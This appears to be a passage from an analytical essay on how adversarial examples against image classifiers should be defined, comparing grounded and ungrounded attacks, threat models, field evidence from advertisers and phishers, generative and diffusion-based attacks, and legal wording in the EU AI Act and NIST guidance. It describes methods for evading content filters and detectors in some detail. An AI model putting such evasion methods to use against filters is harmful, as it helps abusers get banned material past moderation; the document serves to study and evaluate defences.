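Most of the distortions were obvious. Advertisers had added noise to 48.9% of the images, partly covered 34.8%, rotated 24.9% and blurred 19.0%, sometimes combining several methods. These methods take little skill. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) tests classifiers on visible distortions and points out that standard image editing software offers the types it tests.

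Yuan and colleagues also looked for adverts that used almost invisible changes to get past all four detectors, and found none. To test whether the tool could find such adverts, they made 200 by running a standard optimisation attack against Yahoo's detector. The detector missed all 200, and the tool caught 196. This is fairly good evidence that advertisers on these two platforms weren't using such attacks at the time.

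However, these advertisers started from existing pictures. Of the 4,353 adverts, 3,981 shared explicit content with at least one other. In one campaign of 1,325 adverts, 1,238 were variants of a single picture. Like attacks that put stickers on a stop sign, these attacks modify an existing input but have no norm bound.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether attackers use a model's gradients, as PGD does. They found no case of this in the AI Incident Database, a public record of incidents involving AI. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found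 tricks that attackers have used for decades.

This sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, but a gradient attack can make a model confidently wrong, as Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits did. Pages altered this way might never have reached the experts. In their poster for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may compute gradients even though no one can prove it yet.

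They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get past a phishing detector that they could query but not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries doesn't fully measure what an attack requires. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the human effort.

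Whether attackers compute gradients is a separate question from whether they start from an existing image. Song and colleagues' attack optimises over a generator's outputs and needs no existing image, while an advertiser with a blur tool alters an existing image without computing gradients. Evidence that real attackers use simple methods is therefore a reason to doubt that PGD resembles what they do, but it doesn't show whether they start from an existing image.

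A newer field study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of where phishers get their starting inputs. The researchers tested detectors that compare web pages with the pages and logos of well-known brands. The main test set had 451,514 real phishing pages, collected between July 2021 and July 2023. The researchers then examined 6,000 misses by hand, 1,000 from each of six detectors.

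For the four detectors that rely on logos, visible changes accounted for 55.5%, 73.6%, 35.1% and 76.0% of the misses. Phishers had removed logos, changed their colours or, in one case, rewritten "facebook" in capitals. Some of these changes may not have been meant to evade detection. For two of the detectors, the most common visible change was an outdated logo, which a phisher could have copied without considering the detector.

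In the remaining misses, the logo looked much like the real one. Ji and colleagues suggest that some of these logos could have been subtly manipulated on purpose, partly because most of the similarity scores fell just below the detectors' thresholds. This is weak evidence, since any logo that a detector fails to match will score below the threshold, whatever the reason. For one detector, the reported range of 0 to 40 covers every score below its threshold of 40. They also analysed a Facebook logo with changes that people would probably overlook but that may have affected the detector. Even if someone made those changes on purpose, a single example isn't enough to tell how common the practice is.

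Phishers start from existing items, since they copy a brand's page and logo. But a tester can't reuse the original's label, as they could with a labelled photograph, because the brand's own page is legitimate and a copy at another address is phishing.

Work from 2026 adds little about what attackers do in the field. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a May paper on systems that detect network intrusions, repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It adds no new field data, but it explains why these attacks would be difficult. Outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients, operators don't design these systems for outsiders to query, and an attacker can't freely change one feature of network traffic without affecting others.

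Real attackers, then, seem to care little about keeping changes small, but many of them do start from an existing input. A supporter of the broad definition can accept this, because the definition also covers attacks that start from one. Advertisers reuse a picture because it saves work, and if a new defence recognised every variant of that picture, they could use another one or generate one. The pirates can't switch to a different original, so the known original is a real constraint on them that a defender can use.

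### Whether robustness becomes plain accuracy

If every valid input that a model gets wrong counts as an adversarial example, the term seems to mean only "error", and robustness seems to mean only accuracy. Song and colleagues' set U is open to this objection because it includes everyday mistakes.

One reply is that the broad definition, unlike U, requires intent. This keeps the two terms apart, but oddly, it makes the same blurry snapshot an ordinary error when a tourist uploads it and an adversarial example when an attacker does. Gilmer and colleagues can accept this, since what matters to them is who supplied the input.

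This reply works less well for the test set attack. The attacker selects an input but doesn't design one, so a strict reading of the definition excludes the attack. On a looser reading, any test error becomes an adversarial example once somebody submits it on purpose. The developer has the same errors to fix either way, so the attacker's intent can determine what to call an input but not how to measure robustness.

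A better reply is that test accuracy only measures performance on inputs that arrive by chance, whereas an attacker chooses them, as with the repaired model on the line. Gilmer and colleagues cite a less contrived result from experiments on artificial spheres, where an adversary could reliably find errors even when the test error was below 10⁻⁸. Someone drawing inputs at random would need more than 100 million tries on average to find one.

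Goodfellow goes further in a dissent within the same paper. His co-authors argue that a classifier which errs over a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack, and that researchers should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it raises the test error. Goodfellow replies that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. The frequency of errors matters for ordinary learning, while security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them, and whether different models share them.

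His example is the fast gradient sign method. It produces a single point for each starting image, and together these points have zero volume, so a random draw will practically never land on one. Yet most undefended models misclassify these points, and an attacker can compute them directly.

Suppose one filter misses 5% of banned pictures, with no pattern that anyone can discover, while another misses only 1% but passes any picture with a green border. The second filter has better test accuracy, but it becomes useless once people learn about the border.

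Goodfellow's dissent weakens part of the case that his co-authors make with the test set attack. The difference between eight tries and twenty matters only if the attacker has to guess where the errors are. The dissent is also the best answer to the claim that robustness reduces to accuracy, because accuracy on a test set doesn't measure how easily an attacker can find or repeat an error.

The objection does succeed against one version of the broad view. If the attacker may submit any valid input and search for as long as necessary, a single error anywhere is enough. Robustness then means making no errors on valid inputs, and every model that makes one scores zero. To compare imperfect models, a tester has to limit something, such as the attacker's knowledge, the number of tries or the cost. Gilmer and colleagues account for this by requiring that, in a useful threat model, no practical attack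 or defence should succeed every time.

A developer also has to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness. Goodfellow suggests basing this on how often attackers are likely to be present. In his evaluation with Kannan and Kurakin, one defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A second defended model was never the best choice, however common the attackers. These results are for a ten-step norm-bounded attack, but the same calculation works for the test set attack or any other attack with a measurable success rate.

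## The case for letting each threat model decide

By Goodfellow's calculation, a defended model can be better for one system and an undefended model for another, depending on how often each is attacked. A third view applies similar reasoning to the definition of adversarial examples. On this view, neither the grounded nor the broad definition is right in general, so whoever writes the threat model has to state whether the attacker has a starting input, where it comes from, and whether the attacker could have used a different one.

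Gilmer and colleagues come close to this position, although they adopt the broad definition. They want every security paper on adversarial examples to define the term and to motivate the definition with at least one real system. They also warn researchers against careless assumptions about the starting point. For example, if a defence is meant to keep objectionable pictures off a website, any such picture is a possible starting point, and the evaluation should reflect that.

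One of their examples of good practice is an older study of spam. Spammers were misspelling the words that filters look for, so the study developed a filter that could handle misspellings. Spammers could still get past it in other ways, but it dealt with an attack that was common at the time.

### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues' five action spaces differ in what the attacker may submit and whether the attacker must start from a particular input.

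| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Starting input supplied? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A version of the supplied input that people can't tell from the original | Yes | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Any version of the supplied input that keeps its content | Yes | A harasser posts a compromising photograph of one particular person |
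| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input | No | People banned from a building try to get any one of their group past face recognition while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | No | A troll tries to get any objectionable picture onto a social media site |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | No | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

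An attacker with a "no" in the third column can still start from something. The banned group start with their own faces, and the troll may well blur an existing picture. Under Fenaux and Kerschbaum's Definition 2, the blurred picture is a grounded adversarial example, even though the troll's threat model includes no starting input. The two definitions depend on how somebody made an input, while an action space also covers what the attacker could have submitted instead. Knowing those alternatives is more useful to defenders, because blocking one picture may stop the harasser but hardly affects the troll.

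Malware authors are in the same position as the troll. Their program has to do its damage, but they can otherwise rewrite or encrypt the code as they like. Gilmer and colleagues found at least two papers on defences for malware detectors that assumed a much weaker attacker, who makes only a few changes to the features of an existing sample. They thought it implausible that a malware author would accept such a limit.

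The right row can also depend on the model's surroundings. The banned group have to look like ordinary visitors only because guards are watching. If the building's owner removes the guards, the attack becomes unconstrained, even though the model hasn't changed. Physical limits don't determine the row, because an attacker in any row might have to show the camera something that physically exists, as the phone thief does.

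The action spaces also allow a check on test results. An attacker with fewer restrictions can always copy a more restricted one, so a defence shouldn't do better against the freer attacker. Gilmer and colleagues call a better result against the freer attacker "hardness inversion" and treat it as evidence of an incomplete test. If a filter appears to stop 80% of harassers but 95% of trolls with the same skills and number of tries, the tester probably hasn't found the trolls' best attack.

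### One filter and two attackers

Some invented numbers show how much the choice of threat model can matter. A website's filter misses 1 in 1,000 banned pictures. A harasser who wants to post one particular picture, unaltered, has a 0.1% chance of success. Trying again doesn't help, because the filter always gives the same result for the same file.

The troll has 1,000 unrelated banned pictures and doesn't mind which one gets through. If the filter's misses are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

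1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63%. If the site limits the troll to 20 uploads, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%.

Both attackers submit existing pictures unchanged, so the distinction between grounded and ungrounded doesn't separate the two attackers. As with the test set attack, a strict reading wouldn't count either picture as an adversarial example. Yet the troll with no upload limit is about 630 times as likely to succeed, entirely because the troll can choose among pictures. I think this is the best argument for the third view, because a threat model can include that freedom and neither definition does.

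The two attackers also call for different measurements. For the harasser, the right figure is the miss rate per picture. For the troll, it is the chance that at least one of the allowed uploads gets through. If the concern is the volume of banned material, a better measure might be the expected number of uploads that get through, which is 1 for 1,000 uploads and 0.02 for 20.

The useful defences differ too. An upload limit helps a lot against the troll but does nothing against the harasser's single unaltered picture. Without the limit, the developer would have to cut the miss rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 50,000 to hold the troll to the same 2% chance. A ban after the first blocked upload would lower that chance further, to 0.1% per account.

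To stop the harasser, the site could fingerprint the picture once the victim reports it and block any copies. The harasser would then have to alter the picture while keeping the person recognisable, so robustness to such alterations becomes important. Blocking one picture this way would not stop the troll, who could still post 999 others.

If trolls settle on one method and keep using it, the site can collect examples and retrain the filter, but that may come too late for the harasser's victim, who is harmed as soon as one upload succeeds. Gilmer and colleagues point out that sites often let users flag pictures the filter missed, which could make even a weak filter worth having.

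A change to the filter can help against one attacker and hurt against the other, so whether it is an improvement depends on who is uploading. Suppose a new training method cuts the harasser's success rate with altered pictures from 40% to 20%, but raises the miss rate on unaltered ones from 1 to 2 in 1,000. Without an upload limit, the troll's chance of success rises from 63% to 86%.

The 63% figure holds only if the filter's misses are independent, and real errors tend to cluster. If the troll's pictures are near-copies of one another, the filter will probably catch all of them or none, and the chance of success stays closer to 0.1%. But clustering can also help both attackers. If the filter passes any picture with a green border, the troll can add the border to every upload and the harasser can add it to the one picture that matters.

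### A game with a bit for the starting input

Fenaux and Kerschbaum formalize threat models like these as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker gets information from oracles, which are functions that return whatever the threat model lets the attacker know. Some oracles cover the model, its data, its training and its defences. The input oracle covers the starting input and has a bit that determines what it returns. If the bit is 0, the attack is grounded and the oracle returns a benign input x and its true label y, but if it is 1, the oracle returns neither. A second bit records whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, in which case the oracle also returns that target label.

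The game has three other main parts. The generator is the attack algorithm, which produces an input x′ and its true label y′. The distinguisher D models detection. It outputs 1 if it classifies an input as adversarial and 0 if not, and it can represent a human reviewer, an automatic check or a distance limit. The success test determines who won.

With PGD on MNIST, one round goes like this:

1. The defender trains the model.
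2. The bit is 0, so the oracle gives the attacker a handwritten 3 as x, and the label 3 as y.
3. The generator runs PGD from x and produces x′.
4. The attacker checks x′ with a copy of the distinguisher, which tests whether any pixel has moved more than 0.3 from its value in x. PGD never exceeds the limit, so x′ passes. With another attack, the attacker might have to go back to step 3 for a new candidate.
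5. The attacker submits x′, and the defender applies D. If D outputs 1, the model gives no answer and the attacker loses.
6. Otherwise the model gives an answer r, and the attacker wins if r ≠ y. An answer of 8 is a win.

In the diagram of the game, the attacker's copy of the distinguisher has access to the input oracle, but the defender's D receives only x′. This is a problem for step 5 because D can't measure the distance from x to x′ without knowing x. Both sides can accept a distance limit as a rule before a test, but a deployed system can't use that limit to detect attacks because the system never sees x.

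In an attack like Song and colleagues', the attacker searches a generative model's output for a picture of a 3 that the classifier misclassifies. The bit is 1, so the oracle returns no image and no label. The generator outputs both x′ and the label y′ = 3.

The distinguisher D has no x to compare with x′, so it must judge x′ alone, perhaps by whether it looks like a real digit. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's general definition of indistinguishability suits this case. It requires D to flag adversarial and benign inputs at the same rate. If D flags 5% of each, it can't tell them apart. Comparing the rates requires a collection of benign inputs but no particular original. Fenaux and Kerschbaum concede that exact equality is too strict in practice and offer a looser version.

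If x′ passes, the model outputs, say, 8. The attacker wins if r ≠ y, but y has no value, because the input oracle is the game's only source of y and doesn't return one when the bit is 1. The only label available is y′, which comes from the attacker's generator.

Replacing y with y′ would let the game finish, but it would also let the attacker's algorithm set the label it is judged against. If the generator is meant to draw a 3 but produces a clear 8, and the model correctly answers 8, the game would record a win for the attacker. A better repair uses the ground-truth function that Fenaux and Kerschbaum define at the start of their paper, which assigns a true label to any input. The attacker would win if r differs from the true label of x′. This would also correct the scoring of grounded attacks that change the true label, since the present test compares the model's answer with the label of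 the original input. However, someone would have to work out the true label of every new picture.

The success test for targeted attacks has a different gap. The attacker wins if the model outputs the target label, so the game doesn't need y. But an attacker whose target is "dog" can win by submitting an ordinary photograph of a dog. The model labels it "dog", and nothing in it should trigger the distinguisher. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's definition of a targeted adversarial example rules this out by requiring the target to differ from the true label, but their success test omits that condition. The omission matters little when the attacker must stay close to a photograph of a cat.

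These gaps are easy to repair on paper, and they don't count against the idea of a bit. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's worked example is PGD, with the bit set to 0, which may be why they didn't notice the missing label.

The game also separates receiving a starting input from being restricted by it, which the action spaces combine. An attacker can ignore a starting input unless a distinguisher compares the submission with it. A troll with a folder of banned pictures has many starting inputs but doesn't have to stick to any of them, while the harasser has one and must stick to it. A complete threat model therefore has to specify both what the attacker receives and what the submission must have in common with it.

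### A score, and a missing comparison

A high success rate is less impressive against a model that often errs anyway. Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose a relative score that takes this into account:

score = (attack success rate)² − (error rate on benign inputs)²

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the attacker would have done better with benign inputs. In one case, an attack called BIA fooled an ImageNet classifier 95.56% of the time. The classifier's error rate on benign images was 24.39%, so the score is 0.9556² − 0.2439², or 0.854.

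Squaring the rates has an odd effect. The difference of two squares equals the difference of the rates multiplied by their sum, so the same amount of added error earns a higher score against a worse model. Results for an attack called ACG on two defended ImageNet models show this:

| | Error on benign images | Attack success rate | Added error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate model | 31.54% | 60.9% | 29.4 points | 0.271 |
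| Less accurate model | 47.08% | 74.34% | 27.3 points | 0.331 |

The attack did more damage to the more accurate model but got a lower score on it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum believe their score is fairer than subtracting the benign error rate, but in this case subtraction gives the more sensible ranking.

Ungrounded attacks also need a different baseline. A classifier may misclassify many generated images because they look slightly odd, even if nobody searched for errors. Suppose it errs on 5% of test images and 20% of ordinary generated ones, and an attack succeeds 30% of the time. The score is 0.0875 against the first baseline and 0.05 against the second. The second baseline is fairer because it doesn't credit the attacker's search with errors caused by the generator's flaws.

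Fenaux and Kerschbaum didn't need such a baseline, because they never compared attacks that start from a benign input with attacks that don't. They gathered 83 papers, mostly from 2022 onwards, and narrowed them to 20 by quality and relevance. Their summary tables list the distance measure and what each attacker knows about the model, data and training, but not whether the attack has a benign starting input. Their comparison of success rates covers only untargeted attacks with indistinguishable perturbations, on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The framework includes the starting input, but the survey provides no evidence about how much difference it makes.

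Their other results suggest that the answer would vary with the attacker. Training data added little for attackers who already had the model's parameters, but seemed critical for those who had to prepare their attack on other models. A starting image might likewise help an attacker without a good generator much more than one who has one. To test this, a researcher would have to run grounded and ungrounded attacks against the same model, with the same knowledge, number of queries and detector.

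Even the grounded attacks in the survey were hard to compare. Among those that transferred from other models to ImageNet classifiers, one could change each pixel by up to 10/256, another by up to 8/256, and a third could completely rewrite 1,024 pixels. Only two of the papers compared used an existing evaluation framework, RobustBench.

The main drawback of letting each threat model decide is that readers can't easily compare results if every research group writes its own threat model. A developer can also pick the one that makes a defence look best. Gilmer and colleagues suggest shared tests that would reduce the problem. For example, researchers could agree on several families of changes that preserve a picture's content, leave one family out of training, and test the model on it.

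A threat model can also be wrong. The 2% figure for the troll assumes a single account, but a troll with 50 accounts has 1,000 uploads again and a 63% chance. Gilmer and colleagues quote earlier advice that designers should make "minimal assumptions about what can realistically be kept secret" from an attacker. According to the same advice, assuming an attacker who knows everything may be too pessimistic. This doesn't settle how many accounts the troll has, so the site would have to estimate that from its own records.

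A supporter of the broad definition could reply that the third view is the same definition with a restriction added. Once a threat model fixes the action space, an adversarial example is any input in that space that somebody designed to cause an error. This seems right about the definition. The third view is more useful as a rule that nobody should call a model robust without saying which inputs the attacker could have submitted. But people who write laws and standards can't attach a threat model to every use of the term, so they have to choose a general wording.

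### Definitions in law and standards

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission reproduces it, lists "adversarial examples or model evasion" among the attacks that technical measures for high-risk AI systems should address. Its wording follows the broad definition.

The duty is closer to the third view. The Act requires measures against these attacks only "where appropriate", and security solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A company therefore has to work out which attackers its system faces before it can know what the law requires. The text offers little help with this because, as the law firm Lewis Silkin remarks, it does little to explain the vulnerabilities it lists.

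The broad wording may also be applied more narrowly in practice. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, introduces the problem through perturbations of test data, which by definition start from an original input. Under Article 15, the Commission must also encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. If these are based on existing image benchmarks, they will probably test small changes to known pictures.

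NIST follows the grounded definition. The 2025 edition of AI 100-2, its guide to attacks on machine learning, adds that evasion attacks produce examples "similar to the original sample". This is narrower than Fenaux and Kerschbaum's Definition 2, which doesn't require similarity. NIST mentions distance metrics only as one way to judge similarity, and it allows visible changes, since it describes the results as "often" imperceptible. It also assumes an existing input in its list of attackers' capabilities, where it describes control of testing data as the ability to "add perturbations to testing samples".

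NIST offers its guide as standard terminology for people in machine learning and cybersecurity, so a company might reasonably use it to plan tests for Article 15. If the company tested only modified samples, its tests would fit NIST's description of an evasion attack but miss inputs that the Act's wording covers.

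## Whether robustness near known inputs protects against new ones

A company that tests its model only on modified samples could still be safe from other inputs if robustness to small changes carries over to them. Song and colleagues tested this in 2018 by generating images from scratch and giving them to models that other researchers had built to withstand small changes.

### How Song and colleagues made their pictures

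They used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, produces pictures and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other pushes the generator to produce more convincing pictures. This generator was class-conditional, meaning it took a class, such as "3", as input along with a latent code z, a list of random numbers that determines everything else about the picture. An auxiliary classifier, trained alongside, learned to predict the class of each picture.

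To attack a model f, Song and colleagues looked for a code that minimised a loss with three terms:

loss = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

- L₀ = −log f(wrong label | picture). This term falls as f becomes more confident in the wrong label.
- L₁ = the average, over the numbers in the code, of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0). This term keeps the search near its random starting code z⁰. With ε = 0.1, moving a number from 0.5 to 0.58 costs nothing, while moving it to 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.3. Without the term, the search might return the same picture for a class every time.
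- L₂ = −log c(intended class | picture), where c is the auxiliary classifier. This term rewards pictures that c still recognises as the intended class.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how much the last two terms count. On MNIST, Song and colleagues set λ₂ to zero, so only the generator's training kept a picture of a 3 looking like a 3.

The search for a misclassified 3 goes like this:

1. Draw a random code z⁰ and generate a 3 from it.
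2. Adjust the code in the direction that lowers the loss, and generate the picture again. Repeat this a fixed number of times, which was 100 for the certified models.
3. If f now gives a wrong label, keep the picture. If not, discard it and start again from a new random code.

Every picture this procedure produces fools f, but it may no longer show a 3. Song and colleagues therefore paid five people to label each picture and took the majority vote. The labellers could also choose "N/A" for a picture that looked wrong or belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote was correct 99.6% of the time.

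### What the percentages count

Song and colleagues first attacked two certified MNIST models. For perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, the certificates guaranteed that no attack could succeed on more than 35.0% of images for one model and 5.8% for the other. The team generated 1,000 pictures of each digit for each model. People confirmed the intended label for 86.6% of the pictures that fooled the weaker model and 88.8% of those that fooled the stronger one.

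The 1s had the worst results, at 48.3% and 57.3% for the two models, followed by the 7s, at about 81% for both. A 1 and a 7 can look alike, so some of the "errors" may be images in which the search turned one digit into the other.

The 88.8% and 5.8% are shares of different groups, so they don't show that generated pictures are fifteen times as effective. The 5.8% is a share of given images, most of which no perturbation within the limit can turn into an error. Because the search discarded pictures that didn't fool the model, the 88.8% is a share of only those that already had.

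A perturbation attack scored this way would also look very successful. Suppose it works on 5 of every 100 test images. If the attacker keeps only those 5, and people confirm the labels of nearly all of them, the "success rate" is close to 100%, even though the attack failed on the other 95. A fair comparison would need the share of random starting codes that led to a confirmed error within a fixed number of steps, which Song and colleagues don't report.

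Song and colleagues showed that errors outside the certified region are plentiful and that a computer can find them, which is enough to worry a developer whose attackers can submit any digit they like. They point out that this doesn't mean the certified defence is broken, because they tested it under a different threat model.

### Adversarially trained models

Song and colleagues also attacked three adversarially trained models. One was the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD. Another classified house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN), and the third classified the gender of celebrities in photographs (CelebA). This time each picture had to produce one particular wrong label. A variant of the attack could also add a small amount of noise to the generated picture.

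| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Success of perturbation attack | Generated pictures that kept their label | The same, with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The same caution applies here, because the perturbation figures are shares of given images, while the last two columns are shares of pictures that the search had already selected because they fooled the model.

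The transfer test is more informative because its pictures were not selected for fooling the models being tested. Song and colleagues took the pictures that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' network, removed those whose labels people had rejected, and tested other MNIST models on the rest.

| Model | Accuracy on real digits | On generated digits | On generated digits with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
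| Same design as Mądry and colleagues' network, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet (another design), ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Weaker certified model | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Stronger certified model | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

An ordinary network with the same design correctly classified 95.1% of the digits that the defended network got wrong. So most of these digits weren't inherently hard to classify, and the errors were largely specific to the network the attack had targeted.

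Comparing the two ResNets gives a rough idea of how much adversarial training helps against new pictures. The training helped by 11 points when the pictures included noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, but by only one point when they didn't. This is consistent with the training protecting against noise added to any digit, new or old, but doing little about unusual shapes. With only one pair of networks, though, the one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

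### The missing bound or the missing start?

Unlike PGD, Song and colleagues' attack has no starting image and no limit on how far a picture may be from a real one. No experiment can remove only the starting image, because that would also remove the limit. But an attacker can keep the image and drop the limit, and results from such attacks suggest that the missing limit is enough to cause the damage.

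To see whether an attacker could simply use PGD with larger perturbations, Song and colleagues raised ε until PGD did about as well as their own attack. Against the stronger certified model, PGD succeeded 83.5% of the time at an ε of 0.2, compared with a guaranteed maximum of 5.8% at 0.1. Both figures are shares of given images, so they can be compared fairly. Against the weaker model, PGD needed an ε of 0.31 to reach 86.0%.

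The researchers objected to large perturbations because people can see them. They showed people an adversarial image beside an ordinary digit and asked which was artificial. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Target | PGD pictures identified | Generated pictures identified |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker certified model | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Stronger certified model | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The generated digits were harder to spot, but people still identified them more than three-quarters of the time. That advantage matters only if someone is checking the images, and a reviewer who sees one image at a time has a harder task than these participants did. Generators have also improved a great deal since 2018.

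Gilmer and colleagues tried two cruder attacks on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST defence, both starting from real digits. In the background attack, the attacker could change everything except the digit and its immediate surroundings, defined as every pixel brighter than 0.7 and any pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of such a pixel. The network had no robustness to this attack, although anyone could still read the digits. The other attack drew a random line across the digit.

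| Attack on the MNIST defence | Starts from a real digit? | Limited to 0.3 per pixel? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published perturbation attack | Yes | Yes | 10.4% of test images misclassified |
| Changed background | Yes | No | 0% robust accuracy |
| Random line | Yes | No | Median of six queries to an error |
| Generated digits | No | No | 85.2% of pictures that fooled the network kept their label |

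The background attack already brings robust accuracy to zero, so removing the starting image can't lower it further. This network's robustness therefore depends on the size of the change rather than on whether the attack is grounded. It resists changes of the size it was trained on and fails on larger ones, even when the attacker starts from a familiar digit.

Training with a larger ε wouldn't solve the problem. The altered backgrounds moved the images so far that a norm ball of that size around a digit would also contain digits of other classes. Gilmer and colleagues also cite work showing that the same defence fails against small perturbations under other norms, so an attacker can succeed with small changes of a kind that the training left out.

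Training against small perturbations can also add errors, because a model that has learned to ignore small changes may ignore one that changes the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes attacks that make a limited change to an MNIST digit so that people see a different digit but the model doesn't change its answer. On the examples made under the l∞ norm where people had switched their label, five classifiers gave only one correct answer between them. Overall, the models that were more robust to ordinary perturbations agreed with people less often on these digits.

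### Diffusion models

MNIST digits are small and simple, and the generators of 2018 worked poorly on anything much harder. Recent attacks use diffusion models, which begin with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture appears. At each step, an attacker can nudge the picture towards one that a chosen classifier misclassifies. If the process begins with pure noise, the attack is ungrounded. Many attacks instead use the diffusion model to rework an existing photograph, which makes them grounded but not norm-bounded.

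*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks with and without a benign starting image on ImageNet. Its own attack starts from noise and uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator. To make an image of a burger that a classifier labels as a banana, it steers the generator partly towards the prompt "banana and burger", because classifiers often rely on features that merely tend to accompany a class. AdvClass, an earlier method, also starts from noise but uses only the classifier's gradient. DiffAttack, ACA and NCF start from existing photographs. The first two alter them with diffusion models, and NCF changes their colours.

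The table gives the share of pictures that each model misclassified. The attacks used the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-50, so the results for the two adversarially trained models measure how well the attacks transfer to them.

| Attack | Starting image | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet | Adversarially trained Inception | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | – | 5.3% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
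| PGD | Yes | 99.4% | 4.9% | 8.1% | 17.6% |
| NCF | Yes | 74.8% | 28.2% | 31.2% | 35.0% |
| DiffAttack | Yes | 92.5% | 35.3% | 43.3% | 47.2% |
| ACA | Yes | 78.8% | 49.8% | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| AdvClass | No | 99.9% | 38.7% | 41.1% | 45.7% |
| NatADiff | No | 99.3% | 65.3% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

(For AdvClass and NatADiff, these are the versions that aim for the wrong class closest in meaning to the right one.)

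NatADiff had the highest transfer rates, and Collins and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gave no meaningful protection against it. Their other results support this. With ResNet-50 as the guide, the adversarially trained ResNet made errors on 65.3% of NatADiff's images, slightly fewer than the 72.1% for an ordinary ResNet-152. With an Inception model as the guide, the adversarially trained ResNet made errors on 70.1%, slightly more than the ordinary ResNet's 65.7%.

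The size of the change again seems to matter more than the starting image. ACA, which edits photographs, transferred better than AdvClass, which doesn't need any. Collins and colleagues attribute NatADiff's lead over ACA partly to not needing a source image, but the two methods also steer the picture differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the source image.

A bigger problem with the ungrounded rows is that the attack may not explain the errors they record. Collins and colleagues note that an AdvClass picture is nearly identical to the one Stable Diffusion would have made from the same noise without the attack. The attack adds only a small perturbation, and small perturbations transferred poorly here in PGD's results. Yet when AdvClass aimed at random wrong classes, whichever model guided the attack, every other model misclassified between 26% and 40% of the pictures.

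The most likely explanation is that these classifiers misclassify around a third of Stable Diffusion's pictures even without an attack. If so, much of the apparent attack success in the last two rows is ordinary error on generated pictures, which the table's baseline doesn't measure because it uses real photographs.

The labels are also uncertain. The main text of *NatADiff* reports automatic image-quality scores but no human labelling. Song and colleagues had five people check every digit, though digits are much easier to label than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Checking matters more for NatADiff because it deliberately mixes two classes, and a classifier that answers "banana" for a picture of both a burger and a banana has hardly made an error.

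*ScoreAdv* gives some evidence that robustness near known inputs partly protects against new ones. Its diffusion attack fooled an ordinary Inception model 93.4% of the time and an adversarially trained one 57.6% of the time, while PGD fooled them 94.2% and 30.8% of the time. Adversarial training therefore helped against both attacks, but much less against the diffusion attack. Several of the reported quality scores measure similarity to an original image, so these tests probably used the method's optional reference image. The results are therefore better evidence about large edits to existing images than about images generated from scratch.

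Other recent work doesn't fill the gap. Roy, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAIGen*, used a diffusion attack guided by one ImageNet model to fool three others 70.6%, 80.8% and 97.8% of the time. They say the method "preserves image structure", which suggests that it edits existing pictures. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran a large human study of unrestricted attacks but left out those without a reference image. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), nobody has built a benchmark specifically for adversarial inputs from diffusion models. Until someone does, each group will choose its own generator, target models and label checks, so success rates will be hard to compare.

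### When a stronger attacker does worse

Some results seem to show that models are safer from unrestricted attacks than from small perturbations. This is another case of hardness inversion, like the filter that seemed to stop more trolls than harassers. It usually happens because the search for an attack got stuck on a weak input when stronger ones existed.

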